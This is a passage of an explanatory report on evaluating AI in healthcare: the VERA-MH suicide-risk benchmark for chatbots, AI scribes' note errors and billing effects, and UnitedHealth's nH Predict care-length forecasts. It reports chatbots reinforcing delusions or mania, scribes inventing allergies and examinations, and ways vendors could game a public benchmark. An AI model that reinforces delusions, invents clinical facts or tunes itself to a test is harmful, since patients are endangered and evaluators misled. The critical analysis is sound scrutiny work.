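The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two clinicians rating the same dimension of the same conversation disagreed 17.0% of the time. Random ratings with the same overall frequencies would have differed about 72.2% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 17.0/72.2, or 0.77, which is above the usual minimum of 0.70.

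The judge's agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81 when GPT-4o did the judging, and between 0.77 and 0.82 across the four models the team tried. This doesn't mean the judge was better than the clinicians, because a majority vote removes some individual quirks and so is easier to agree with. When the team treated the judge as one more rater, agreement among all the raters was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone.

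The judge was less good at catching the worst behaviour. The clinicians' majority found a high potential for harm in 106 cases, and the four judges each caught between 82 and 90 of them. They missed the other 15% to 23%, which were *false negatives*, real dangers that a test fails to flag. GPT-4o, as judge, was too lenient in 61 of 1,350 comparisons and too harsh in 53, so its errors largely cancel out in an average. That makes it adequate for comparing two chatbots, but a developer who relied on it to find every dangerous conversation would miss a good number.

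All six clinicians and all the study's authors worked for Spring Health, and every author held shares in the company. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared culture may have inflated the agreement. They also list as limitations the small number of personas (ten at the time), the absence of anyone under 18 and the lack of real conversations, and note that the test has changed since.

Clinicians found the simulated users only moderately convincing, rating the realism of their communication at an average of 2.89 on a scale from 1 to 5. The simulated users' openness about suicidal thoughts matched the instructions in only 36.5% of ratings, so the test may not include enough people who barely hint at such thoughts, who are the hardest to help. Another company, Mpathic, ran a suicide test with 300 role plays and found that chatbots handled explicit risk better than ambiguous cases, according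 to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

A high alpha shows only that the judge applies the rubric much as clinicians do. If the rubric contains the wrong questions, the judge and the clinicians can agree perfectly and both be wrong about whether a chatbot is safe. Nobody has yet shown that people are safer with a chatbot that scores well.

### What general-purpose chatbots scored

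The results for well-known chatbots are hard to compare because they come from different versions of the test. In October 2025, the concept paper reported on GPT-5, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet. GPT-5 received the most "best practice" ratings on each of the five dimensions. Claude Opus was rated "best practice" at detecting risk in 85.7% of its conversations. All three scored so close to the maximum that Belli and colleagues worried the test would soon be too easy, although this version used the lenient judge.

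The clinicians in the validation study were much harsher. They rated 30.7% of the behaviour of GPT-4o, GPT-5.0 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview as best practice, 33.6% as suboptimal, 23.9% as potentially harmful and the rest as not relevant. The chatbots nearly always noticed a risk, but their most common serious failure was not asking about it. In 53.3% of the ratings for confirming risk, the chatbot had never established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe.

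In May 2026, Belli and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4, and published charts for each dimension but no total score. Total scores come mainly from vendors. The Path, a start-up that sells AI therapy, claims a score of 95 for its own product and 65 for consumer chatbots, according to MHealthSpot's *Mental health app The Path raises $14.3M to build safer AI therapy*. The article does not name the chatbots that scored 65.

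A chatbot's total score depends heavily on the formula used to calculate it. In the validation study, excluding "not relevant" ratings, 35% of the three chatbots' ratings were best practice, 38% were suboptimal and 27% were potentially harmful. Together, the chatbots score 54 out of 100 if best practice earns a full point and suboptimal earns half a point, but 73 if both earn a full point. An employer comparing a score of 65 with one of 95 should at least ask whether the same formula, personas and judge produced both.

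### From 76 to 82

Spring Health's own AI helps members organise their thoughts before a first session with a therapist, who then receives a summary. Mathew, the company's chief product officer, reports in *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI* that the AI first scored 76 on VERA-MH. The results suggested that it could do more for people in the seconds between detecting a risk and handing them to a clinician. The company added more supportive, evidence-based guidance for those seconds, and the score rose to 82.

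Mathew doesn't explain how the company calculated either number. If suboptimal behaviour earned half a point, a chatbot could score 82 with 64% of its ratings best practice, 36% suboptimal and none harmful. It could also score 82 with 82% best practice and 18% potentially harmful. The grid would show that the second chatbot's failures are much more serious than the first's.

The rise might also be partly luck, since simulated conversations differ from run to run. Suppose scores for single conversations typically vary by 25 points around their average. Two runs of 200 conversations would then typically differ by about 2.5 points by chance, so a six-point rise would probably be real. With 50 conversations per run, as in the 2025 version, they would typically differ by about 5 points, so chance could easily produce a six-point rise. Mathew doesn't give the number of conversations or the version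 of the test.

#### The case for the company

A safety test is supposed to reveal weaknesses that the developer then fixes. Spring Health found one, described it publicly and released both the lower and higher scores, though it had no obligation to do so. The improvement is also clinically plausible, since someone who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts shouldn't be left with a holding message while the system looks for a clinician.

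Another merit of VERA-MH is that anyone can read and criticize its personas, questions and code. MassHealth and Oklahoma allowed less scrutiny of the targets in their contracts with Pear. Belli and colleagues also discuss Goodhart's law and the risk of gaming in their paper.

It is unsurprising that a vendor wrote the test, because vendors employ clinicians and engineers and can afford the work. A single employer would struggle to produce anything as careful. Sword Health, another digital health company, built MindEval, a benchmark for therapy conversations, and said existing tests "risked optimizing for the wrong things".

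#### The case against it

The same facts also describe a vendor that designed a scale, improved its own score on it and then advertised the result to its customers. Mathew tells employers and health plans that the scores highlight "the necessity" of using tools designed by clinicians rather than general-purpose ones. Hawrilenko had written in a post for the same company that the findings were "not about ranking systems".

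The rubric happens to suit Spring Health's business. The company sells access to human therapists, and a chatbot scores higher on one of the rubric's five dimensions if it guides people to human care. Suicide-prevention guidelines also recommend this, so the choice is easy to defend on its merits. But a company selling a fully automated therapist might have given more weight to keeping a distressed person talking, and other clinicians would then have had to decide which approach was right.

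The comparison with general-purpose chatbots is also uneven. Spring Health's tool has one narrow job and can treat any sign of distress as a reason to call a clinician, while ChatGPT also has to help novelists, nurses and grieving relatives who mention suicide for other reasons. VERA-MH hardly penalises excessive caution. A chatbot that behaved perfectly except that it treated all 100 personas as suicidal would be wrong about the ten with no risk. Under the rules in the validation study, each false alarm counts only as suboptimal on one dimension and makes the other four irrelevant. If suboptimal ratings earn half a point and each dimension has equal weight, the chatbot's total would be 99. Some leniency is right, because a needless question is far better than a missed suicide risk. But most people who talk to a general-purpose chatbot aren't suicidal, and a total based mainly on those who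 are is weak evidence of how the chatbot treats everyone else.

Some points are also easy to gain. More than half the ratings for confirming risk were failures because the chatbot didn't ask a direct question. A developer could add one instruction to ask, which might raise an equally weighted total by more than ten points. Clinicians want the question asked, so this would be a real improvement, but the vendor would learn very little about how to help someone who answers yes.

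Belli and colleagues argue that VERA-MH avoided a common abuse, in which a company releases a benchmark together with the product that tops it. That was true of the October 2025 release, but in April 2026 Spring Health (2026) launched an AI product called Guide and advertised "a safety framework" developed by experts as one of Guide's two distinguishing features.

### Evidence that would settle it

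The change Mathew describes was probably an improvement, because guidance for people waiting for a clinician should help in conversations the company never tested. But Spring Health has not supplied the evidence needed to support the claim "safer than the alternatives".

*Held-out scenarios* are personas that the vendor never sees. The conversations in VERA-MH are new each time, but the 100 personas are public and fixed, so a developer can adjust a product to suit them without meaning to. An outside body could write another 100 and keep them secret. If the old and new versions of Spring Health's AI scored about 76 and 82 on those too, the company would have improved its product and not only its performance on the public test.

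Somebody other than the vendor should also run the test. Belli and colleagues concede that without an independent check of the code version and settings, a company can tune its product to the test or report only its best run. A run costs $220, which a benefits consultant could easily afford. But Spring Health's product isn't open to the public the way ChatGPT is, so an employer would need a contract that gives it the right to test the product.

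The most convincing evidence would come from real use. Spring Health has, or could collect, records of how often its AI flagged a member, how often it missed someone, how quickly a clinician responded and what happened next. Suppose 10,000 members use the chat in a year and the AI flags 200 of them. Independent clinicians could read those 200 conversations and a random 1,000 of the rest. If they found no missed cases among the 1,000, the true rate of misses would probably be below 0.3%. Some doubt would remain, because 0.3% of the 9,800 unflagged members is about 29 people. A company with millions of members could do this kind of audit well, but a single employer would have far too few cases.

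### What the score leaves out

VERA-MH covers only adults. Belli and colleagues cite a survey in which one in eight American adolescents and young adults used chatbots for mental-health support, so excluding minors leaves a large gap. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) describes more than 3,100 exchanges with five AI therapy apps and finds such apps frequently no safer for young people than general-purpose chatbots. The gap also matters to employers whose health plans cover employees' children.

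VERA-MH covers only suicide risk. A chatbot could score 100 and still encourage a manic user to spend their savings, or help someone with an eating disorder to diet. Belli and colleagues chose this narrow scope because a precise test of one danger is more useful than a vague test of several. But the result becomes misleading when a company describes it simply as a safety score.

The test also mostly misses dependence on the chatbot. The rubric penalises a chatbot that encourages users to rely on it more than on other people, but only within a conversation of at most 30 turns. Each conversation starts afresh, so the test can't detect a user who comes back every night for six months and stops seeing friends. AI developers have started to test for related problems, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a benchmark for emotional reliance.

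None of the five dimensions concerns privacy. Employees may well wonder whether an employer that pays for the service could learn what they typed, and in a small company even anonymous totals might identify someone. This worry directly affects safety, because a person who fears for their job will disclose less and so give the chatbot less to detect. The simulated users have no employer, so they don't withhold anything for this reason.

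The test also rates only the chatbot's text and ignores pop-up banners and any handover to a person, so it doesn't measure whether people who are referred for help get it. Spring Health promises a licensed clinician around the clock but gets no credit for the clinician's work. The more serious problem is that a vendor could score well for giving out a telephone number that nobody answers. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* shows that the response after a referral can be measured. In simulated psychiatric crises on two apps sold to schools, a real person was on the phone to the test account's guardian within 15 minutes of the first disclosure.

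### An outside test and a developer's test

In August 2026 Transluce, an AI research organisation, published a much larger evaluation. It ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 versions of AI models, and measured 14 behaviours related to suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania. More than 30 clinical experts helped define and check these behaviours. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, which made the simulated users more realistic.

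The newest models almost never endorsed or assisted suicide in these tests. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newest models still had trouble with less obvious cases, such as creative writing that might really be about the user's own suicide. A test limited to suicide risk could not have shown the difference in how often models reinforced delusions or mania, which may be the most important difference for some users.

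Most tests, including VERA-MH, reach a model through its developer interface (API) rather than the consumer app. Transluce also checked whether this matters and found that, apart from showing banners with crisis contacts, the apps were not generally safer. This supports VERA-MH's approach for general-purpose chatbots, though less so for a product whose main safeguard is a clinician.

Transluce is more independent than Spring Health because it does not compete with the companies it tests. But it needed their cooperation for the usage data and some of the access. It published a template of the legal agreements so readers can judge what it gave up in return.

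AI developers also write their own tests, and have much the same conflict of interest as Spring Health. OpenAI said that an October 2025 update to ChatGPT reduced responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. It had defined that behaviour itself, with advice from more than 170 mental-health experts. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a broader benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. An employer might find it more relevant to what most staff would discuss with a chatbot. A vendor that did well on VERA-MH, MentalHealthBench and Transluce's evaluation would have a much stronger safety claim than one that scored highly only on its own test.

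### Use by purchasers and lawmakers

Spring Health's *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* (February 2026) urged employers, benefits consultants and policymakers to require the VERA-MH standard when they decide whether to adopt AI. Digital Health Insights also saw an opportunity for employers to use a standard test to judge a product before giving it to staff.

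There is little sign that they have done so. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists VERA-MH in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, but its entry, *VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health)*, records no use cases and states that a listing is not an endorsement. No employer appears to have published a contract that makes payment depend on the score. For now, companies make money from their scores by using them in marketing, as The Path does with its 95 and Spring Health with its 82.

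The US House of Representatives has passed a children's online safety package that includes rules for chatbots. In *Advancing Safer AI Standards for Children and Mental Health*, Wood, Spring Health's deputy general counsel, asks the Senate to strengthen the package so that people can see whether an AI system has been evaluated against clinically grounded standards, and offers VERA-MH as one model. Wood acknowledges that the current version of VERA-MH covers only adults and that young people need a separate one. A disclosure requirement would be useful if it covered the full grid, the version of the test and who ran it. If companies had to disclose only that they had taken a test, they could choose an easy one.

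Employers don't need to wait for the law. The validation study warns against using VERA-MH as a comprehensive certification, and a sensible purchaser would treat it as a screening test. A chatbot that does badly on it is probably unsafe for people in crisis. If a chatbot does well, the employer still has to find out who responds when it calls for help, and how quickly.

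## AI note-taking in hospitals: clinicians' time, billing and accurate records

AI note-takers called *ambient scribes* listen to a patient's visit and draft the medical record. The hospital pays for the scribe and chooses how to judge it, mostly by its effect on doctors' time, doctors' wellbeing and the hospital's income. The doctor types less, and an insurer often gets a larger bill. If the record is wrong, the patient bears most of the harm, because the next doctor may rely on it when prescribing.

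### From the recording to the signed note

The doctor usually records the visit on a phone. Speech-recognition software transcribes the recording and labels the speakers, and a large language model condenses the transcript into a draft note. The doctor then corrects the draft and signs it. Singapore General Hospital built its own scribe of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*.

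Errors can enter at every step, and *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from three commercial scribes. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. A scribe recorded Cetraben, a skin cream, as cetirizine, an antihistamine. Another note recorded a grandmother's cancer as the mother's. Scribes also leave things out. One doctor told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note contained only the advice and not the diagnosis. Scribes also record plans as completed. One note listed a heart tracing as done that day, although nobody had yet arranged it.

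Doctors are supposed to catch all this before they sign the note. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) explains why they catch inventions more easily than omissions. A doctor can see an invented sentence and delete it, but has to remember the visit to notice that something is missing, and the scribe was meant to take over that work.

### What the trials measured

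Hospitals can use their records system to measure visits and time spent on documentation, their billing system to measure revenue, and a questionnaire to measure clinician burnout. None of these measurements requires anyone to compare a note with what the patient said.

The first of two randomised trials, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), assigned 238 outpatient physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, its rival Nabla, or their usual methods for two months. In the second, 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin started using Abridge's scribe at different, randomly chosen times over 24 weeks. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that the hospital and a federal grant paid for the Wisconsin trial and the vendor contributed nothing, which makes it a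 good example of a purchaser testing what it buys.

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, a larger study published by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues in April 2026, was not randomised. It compared 1,809 clinicians who got a scribe at five academic centres with 6,772 who didn't.

| | UCLA trial | Wisconsin trial | Five-centre study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time writing notes | Nabla 9.5% less, DAX no clear change | About 20 minutes less per 8-hour day | 16 minutes less per 8 hours of scheduled patient time |
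| Burnout | Some improvement with both products | Less exhaustion and disengagement | Not measured |
| Errors in notes | Doctors' impressions in a survey | Quality scores for a sample of notes | Not measured |
| Patients' health | One mild adverse event reported | No health outcome among the main or secondary measures | Not measured |

AI scribes save clinicians only a little time. Saving 16 minutes over eight hours of half-hour visits amounts to one minute per visit, so a doctor who spent an extra minute checking each draft would lose the whole gain. Low use is part of the reason, as UCLA's doctors used their scribes in only about a third of visits. In the five-centre study, clinicians who used the scribe for at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes. Work outside normal hours, which doctors particularly resent, did not clearly fall. The Wisconsin team first found a statistically significant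 reduction, but it was no longer significant after they removed the most extreme 3% of observations.

The results for burnout are more encouraging. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, reports that at Wisconsin the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%, and the combined burnout score fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. The gain in professional fulfilment was not significant. At UCLA, doctors' exhaustion fell by 0.32 points with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla on a scale from 0 to 4, though the Nabla result could be chance. As in trials of health apps, participants knew whether they had the product, which may have made their answers more positive.

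Surveys outside the trials are weaker evidence. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that burnout among 263 clinicians fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, but it had no comparison group. Harvard Gazette's *Physicians embrace AI note-taking technology* (2025) reports that only 22% of users in Mass General Brigham's pilot answered the follow-up survey at 84 days. In Emory Healthcare's pilot, 11% answered at 60 days, or roughly 60 of 557 users. Such low response rates can skew the results, as with AbEM's questionnaires.

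Minutes saved may not be a good proxy for how doctors feel. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) found that measured savings were modest and only loosely related to the benefits its doctors perceived. In interviews after the Wisconsin trial, clinicians talked about concentrating on the patient and having less to remember. A hospital that dropped an AI scribe because it saved too few minutes might therefore lose the tool's main benefit.

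Neither trial established how often signed notes were wrong. UCLA's doctors reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", but doctors can report only the errors they notice. In Wisconsin's trial, an AI judge gave a sample of 7,966 notes an average of 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. The thoroughness score deserves little weight, because *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) finds that AI judges can check what a note contains but do little better than chance at spotting what it omits.

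### Higher bills

American insurers pay for an office visit according to its level, from 1 for the simplest to 5 for the most complex. Higher *coding intensity* means a rise in the average level or in the number of serious diagnoses on the bill.

UCSF compared 698 of its physicians who adopted scribes with 867 who didn't, using nearly 1.2 million visits. Adopters billed 5.8% more "relative value units", the points from which Medicare calculates a doctor's fee, and saw 2.8% more patients, so roughly half of the increase came from extra visits and half from billing about 2.9% more per visit. The increase was worth $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare's rates, or about $254 a month. In the five-centre study, the gain was $167 a month.

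Vendors' customers report much larger gains. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Rush, McLeod Health and FMOL Health report revenue gains*, McLeod Health gained $2,629 per provider per month with an AI scribe from the company Suki, and FMOL Health gained $862 per user along with a 6.5% rise in level 4 visits for established patients. McLeod's early figures included an 18% rise in patient numbers, which is unlikely to be due entirely to the scribe. Many vendors' products also suggest billing codes, and the vendors advertise higher payments as a benefit, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Early evaluation of AI scribes finds decreased burnout but limited financial ROI*.

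Trilliant Health, a market research company, reported the largest shifts in a study of six health systems with scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at high levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 for established ones, according to HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed*. Scribes can't explain most of this rise, because new billing rules changed how doctors choose a visit's level in 2021 and the five academic centres introduced scribes only from June 2023.

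Both sides nevertheless believe that scribes raise bills. Caroline Pearson, who runs PHTI, the institute that assessed the diabetes apps, told Advisory Board (2026) that investors, health plans and providers privately agreed this was "quite clear". She also told Axios that good data did not yet exist for 2025, when scribes spread widely.

Insurers began reducing payments for high-level visits before the data were available. Digital Health Insights reports that since October 2025, Cigna has automatically cut many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one, and that Aetna Better Health reviews claims in a similar way. Other insurers look for doctors who bill for unusually many high-level visits and pay them one level less, which costs the doctor about $50 a visit on average.

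Cigna's exception for well-documented claims could backfire. AI scribes are very good at producing documentation, so their notes will tend to qualify, while a rushed doctor's short but honest note won't. The rule therefore gives clinics another reason to buy a scribe and penalises small practices that can't afford one.

### Fuller records or inflated ones

Higher bills may be legitimate, reflecting work that doctors did but previously didn't bill for. Riverside Health, which uses Abridge, says in Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes* that doctors often write notes hours after a visit and forget some of what they did, so they don't bill for it. Allison Oakes, Trilliant's research chief, suggests in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* that doctors had probably been under-billing for years, partly for fear of prosecution for false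 claims. Higher bills could also come from inflation, where the note makes a visit look more complex than it was.

An AI scribe can correct underbilling and inflate bills at the same time. Suppose a doctor used to bill 40 of every 100 visits at level 4, but an expert who watched all 100 would have billed 50 at that level. With a scribe, the doctor bills 55. Ten of the 15 extra bills are for real work that used to go unpaid and five are inflation, but the insurer sees only the rise from 40 to 55.

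Two findings seem to support fuller recording. Professional coders at Wisconsin checked 6,110 notes and scored how well the billed diagnoses matched the documentation. Notes written with the scribe averaged 6.87 out of 10, compared with 5.94 for the others. At UCSF, insurers did not reject a larger share of adopters' claims. But both checks compare the bill with the note, without testing whether the note matches the visit. A bill could pass both even if it were based on a note like one of Fox and colleagues' examples, which listed two antibiotics as prescribed when the doctor had offered a choice between them.

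Insurers' strongest evidence of inflated billing concerns hospital coding software, which is a different product from an AI scribe. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers, estimates that a sharp rise in complex diagnoses added $942 million to its members' costs between 2023 and 2025, with no matching change in treatment, according to Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026). About 70% of this came from secondary diagnoses, such as anaemia after bowel surgery, which coding software can pick out from a single laboratory value. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the insurers' accusations unsubstantiated and says hospital patients are older and sicker. LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026) reports that billing companies blame the payment system.

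Fuller recording probably explains a good part of the rise in office visits, since forgetting is common and the increase at UCSF was modest. Nobody has measured how much of the rise it explains, which would require coders to work from recordings. Even honest coding would raise spending, because insurers agreed to their current fees when under-billing was normal. They may cut fees in response, as Pearson expects some to do.

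### Counting the errors

In the most careful recent count of note errors, Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, producing 565 notes. Most of the consultations were recordings with real clinicians or standard research transcripts. An AI model proposed possible errors, two more models tried to refute each one that looked important, and a third broke ties. At least one error survived this check in 177 notes (31.3%). The scribes had no access to patient records, which would normally supply names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates, the rate was 24.8%.

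Of the 617 findings graded against a written clinical rubric, 476 were critical, meaning they could plausibly change treatment or affect safety. This share is high partly because the method had already discarded minor errors. Some findings also describe the same mistake twice. Problems with allergies and medicines were the largest group. Two of the products also recorded physical examinations that supposedly took place during telephone calls.

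Two clinicians checked 33 of the findings and upheld 32. In the same sittings, they reviewed 13 possible errors that the strict count had excluded and judged all of them to be real. The strict count may therefore be too low, or clinicians may tend to agree with whatever someone has flagged. When Fox and colleagues varied the standard of proof on a sample of notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%. Vendors' error rates, like VERA-MH scores, can therefore be compared only when they are measured the same way. Fox works for Composo, an AI evaluation company, but the team published its prompts and findings so that others can repeat the count.

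A study with links to a vendor reported a much lower figure. Doctors reviewed 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found invented information in 1.47% of them, and omissions in 3.45% of the transcript sentences. These rates are per sentence, not per note. If inventions are spread randomly across sentences, a 25-sentence note has a 31% chance of containing at least one, so the low and high figures may come from similar products.

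Doctors make mistakes in their notes too. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison that found made-up information in 31% of its scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' own notes. In another study of 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers, raters scored the AI notes lower on every aspect of quality. Fox and colleagues measured only drafts, but the more important comparison is between signed notes, after doctors have corrected the drafts. It is unknown how many of the errors a busy doctor would catch. Scribes may also make checking harder, because they tend to produce longer notes (Wong, 2026, *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*).

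### Who checks after the purchase

In practice, the clinician who signs the note is responsible for its accuracy. The American Hospital Association stresses that providers have legal, ethical and contractual obligations to bill correctly. Brady (2026) warns in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that a missed error can lead to a malpractice suit. No general American rule appears to require a hospital or vendor to measure an AI scribe's error rate once the scribe is in use. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) says that accuracy may be difficult to verify and that policymakers need more information on performance to decide how much oversight is appropriate.

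An individual doctor is badly placed to do this job, because a doctor sees one note at a time and can't tell whether the scribe has begun to leave out allergies more often. Vendors can also change the product at any time. Afshar and Baumann point out that a hospital gets no notice of updates and can't assume that a scribe works the same way in week 15 as in week 2. Fox and colleagues couldn't obtain a version number for any of the three products they studied.

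Wisconsin monitors its AI scribe more closely than most hospitals could. Its team tests daily figures on documentation and use for sudden changes and investigates any it finds. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) describes the methods so that others can copy them. But if the scribe started to leave more out of its notes, it might save time and these figures might improve.

Checking accuracy directly would not cost much. If clinicians compared 400 randomly chosen signed notes with their recordings and found serious errors in 40, the true rate would probably be between 7% and 13%. At ten minutes a note, the check would take about 67 hours. Wisconsin's spending on human scribes has fallen by $4.4 million, so it could afford to repeat the check every few months. The hospital would need patients' agreement, and a contract that allows it, to keep the recordings long enough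 to check them.

### Whether rested clinicians are safer

Hospitals can argue that doctors' wellbeing is itself a patient-safety measure. *Ambient AI Scribe Technology and Perceived Documentation Efficiency Among Surgeons* states that time spent on documentation makes burnout more likely, and that studies have linked burnout to medical errors and worse outcomes for patients. If so, the tools a hospital buys to relieve its doctors also make its patients safer.

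The two trials give decent support to the first half of this argument, but they were short. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, calculates the range of effects on burnout to expect in a new setting, and that range includes no effect. The second half rests on correlation. Exhausted doctors may make more mistakes, but making a serious mistake is also exhausting, and an understaffed clinic can cause both. No trial has shown that giving doctors a scribe reduces harm to patients.

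Some of the benefit to patients may not depend on burnout. The Wisconsin researchers interviewed 20 patients, who found their clinicians more attentive and the explanations clearer. These patients volunteered from among 856 people invited, so they may have been unusually enthusiastic. Still, a doctor who looks at the patient instead of a keyboard could plausibly notice more.

Even if burnout does cause errors, the scribe's own errors offset some of those it prevents by reducing burnout. If exhausted doctors made a harmful mistake in 2% of visits and other doctors in 1%, reducing the exhausted share from 56.1% to 35.4%, as at Wisconsin, would prevent about 21 harmful mistakes per 10,000 visits. The scribe would cancel this benefit if its signed notes caused 21 more harmful mistakes per 10,000 visits than doctors' own notes do. Far more drafts than that, thousands in every 10,000, contain an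 important error, though doctors will correct many of them and most of the rest will hurt nobody. A trial could measure the errors that remain in signed notes by recording visits with and without the scribe and having clinicians compare every note with what was said.

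## Insurers' software for deciding what care to cover

Insurers can save much more by refusing to pay for care before or during treatment than by disputing doctors' bills afterward, and they increasingly use software to help decide what to refuse. A patient who is wrongly refused may leave a nursing home before they can walk safely, while one who is wrongly approved may have an operation that does no good. Wrong refusals save the insurer money and wrong approvals cost it money, so it has a reason to worry more about wrong approvals.

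### A forecast that became a target

After a stroke or a broken hip, older Americans often spend weeks in a nursing home or rehabilitation unit. About half of them have Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's Medicare programme. The government pays the insurer a fixed sum per member, and the insurer keeps what it doesn't spend on care.

nH Predict estimates how long such a patient will need care. Its maker, naviHealth, has belonged to the insurer UnitedHealth since 2020. The tool compares a new patient with about six million earlier ones and produces an expected number of days, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Press accounts list diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function among the inputs. American Council on Science and Health's *The AIgorithm That Said No* notes that the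 tool's inner workings are secret and that no public figures exist on its accuracy.

A forecast like this can help a family know when to expect someone home and a nurse know when to arrange a walking frame. But Potter describes internal documents in which naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast, and employees who missed it risked discipline.

For a 20-day forecast, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to a case manager's whole caseload, 100 patients with 20-day forecasts would have 2,000 forecast days and an allowance of 20 extra days among them. Two patients who each needed ten extra days would use up that allowance, unless others left early.

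The target also ruins the obvious check on the software, which is to compare forecast stays with actual stays. If employees end stays to match the forecast, the two will agree however bad the forecast is. The comparison also leaves out what matters most to patients, such as whether they could climb their own stairs or were soon back in hospital.

The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, refused 10.9% of requests for this kind of care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. Its refusal rate for nursing homes with skilled care was about nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019. Refusals rose after UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, but these figures don't isolate the effect of nH Predict. The company was automating other parts of its reviews in the same years, and the pandemic disrupted hospital care in 2020.

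### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. In November 2023, his estate and another member's estate sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) accuses the company of overriding patients' doctors with a model that it knows "has a 90% error rate".

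UnitedHealth said the suit had no merit and that it would defend itself vigorously, according to BenefitsPRO (2023). A naviHealth spokesperson said the company did not use the tool to make coverage decisions, The Hospitalist reported. The 1% target makes this statement harder to accept, since employees have little reason to fear a long stay if Medicare's rules alone decide when cover ends. But it doesn't disprove the statement, because employees might have met the target partly by arranging help at home sooner, without refusing anybody.

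The case is still open after three years. According to the website Humanoid Liability, the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith survive. Potter reports that by late September 2026 UnitedHealth had been forced to hand over internal information. Those records could show how often cover ended on the day the software had forecast. Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

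### What the "90% error rate" measures

The 90% figure is the share of *appealed* refusals that were later reversed. Accounts differ on who reversed them. BenefitsPRO refers to federal administrative law judges, while a press report in the AI Incident Database also includes the insurer's internal appeals. The difference matters because only very determined patients get as far as a judge. The plaintiffs' own lawyers now use a lower figure, about 80%, in Clarkson Law Firm's *AI in Healthcare*.

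Neither figure is strong evidence about the software itself. Medicare Advantage insurers as a whole refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. According to Potter, patients or doctors appealed about 12% of those refusals, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. A reversal rate of 80% or 90% is therefore roughly normal for this market, whether or not an insurer uses nH Predict.

The suit also relies on a claim that only 0.2% of patients appeal. The trade publication Healthcare Dive instead traces that number to an analysis of 2021 refusals by the health-policy organisation KFF. That analysis did not count nH Predict cases, and it seems to have covered plans that people under 65 buy for themselves. If so, the true appeal rate in Lokken's kind of plan could be many times higher, though most refusals would still go unchallenged.

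#### A thousand refusals

If an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, ten patients appeal and nine of them win, the reversal rate is 90%. That rate alone can't be used to work out how many of the 1,000 refusals were wrong.

Suppose 10 of an insurer's 1,000 denials are appealed and nine are overturned. If all 10 appeals were decided correctly, the total number of wrong denials could be anything from 9 to 999, because nobody has reviewed the other 990.

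| | Patients with good cases appeal far more often | Everyone is equally likely to appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 90 | 900 |
| Correct refusals | 910 | 100 |
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 9 (1 in 10) | 9 (1 in 100) |
| Appeals against correct refusals | 1 (1 in 910) | 1 (1 in 100) |
| Appeals that succeed | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

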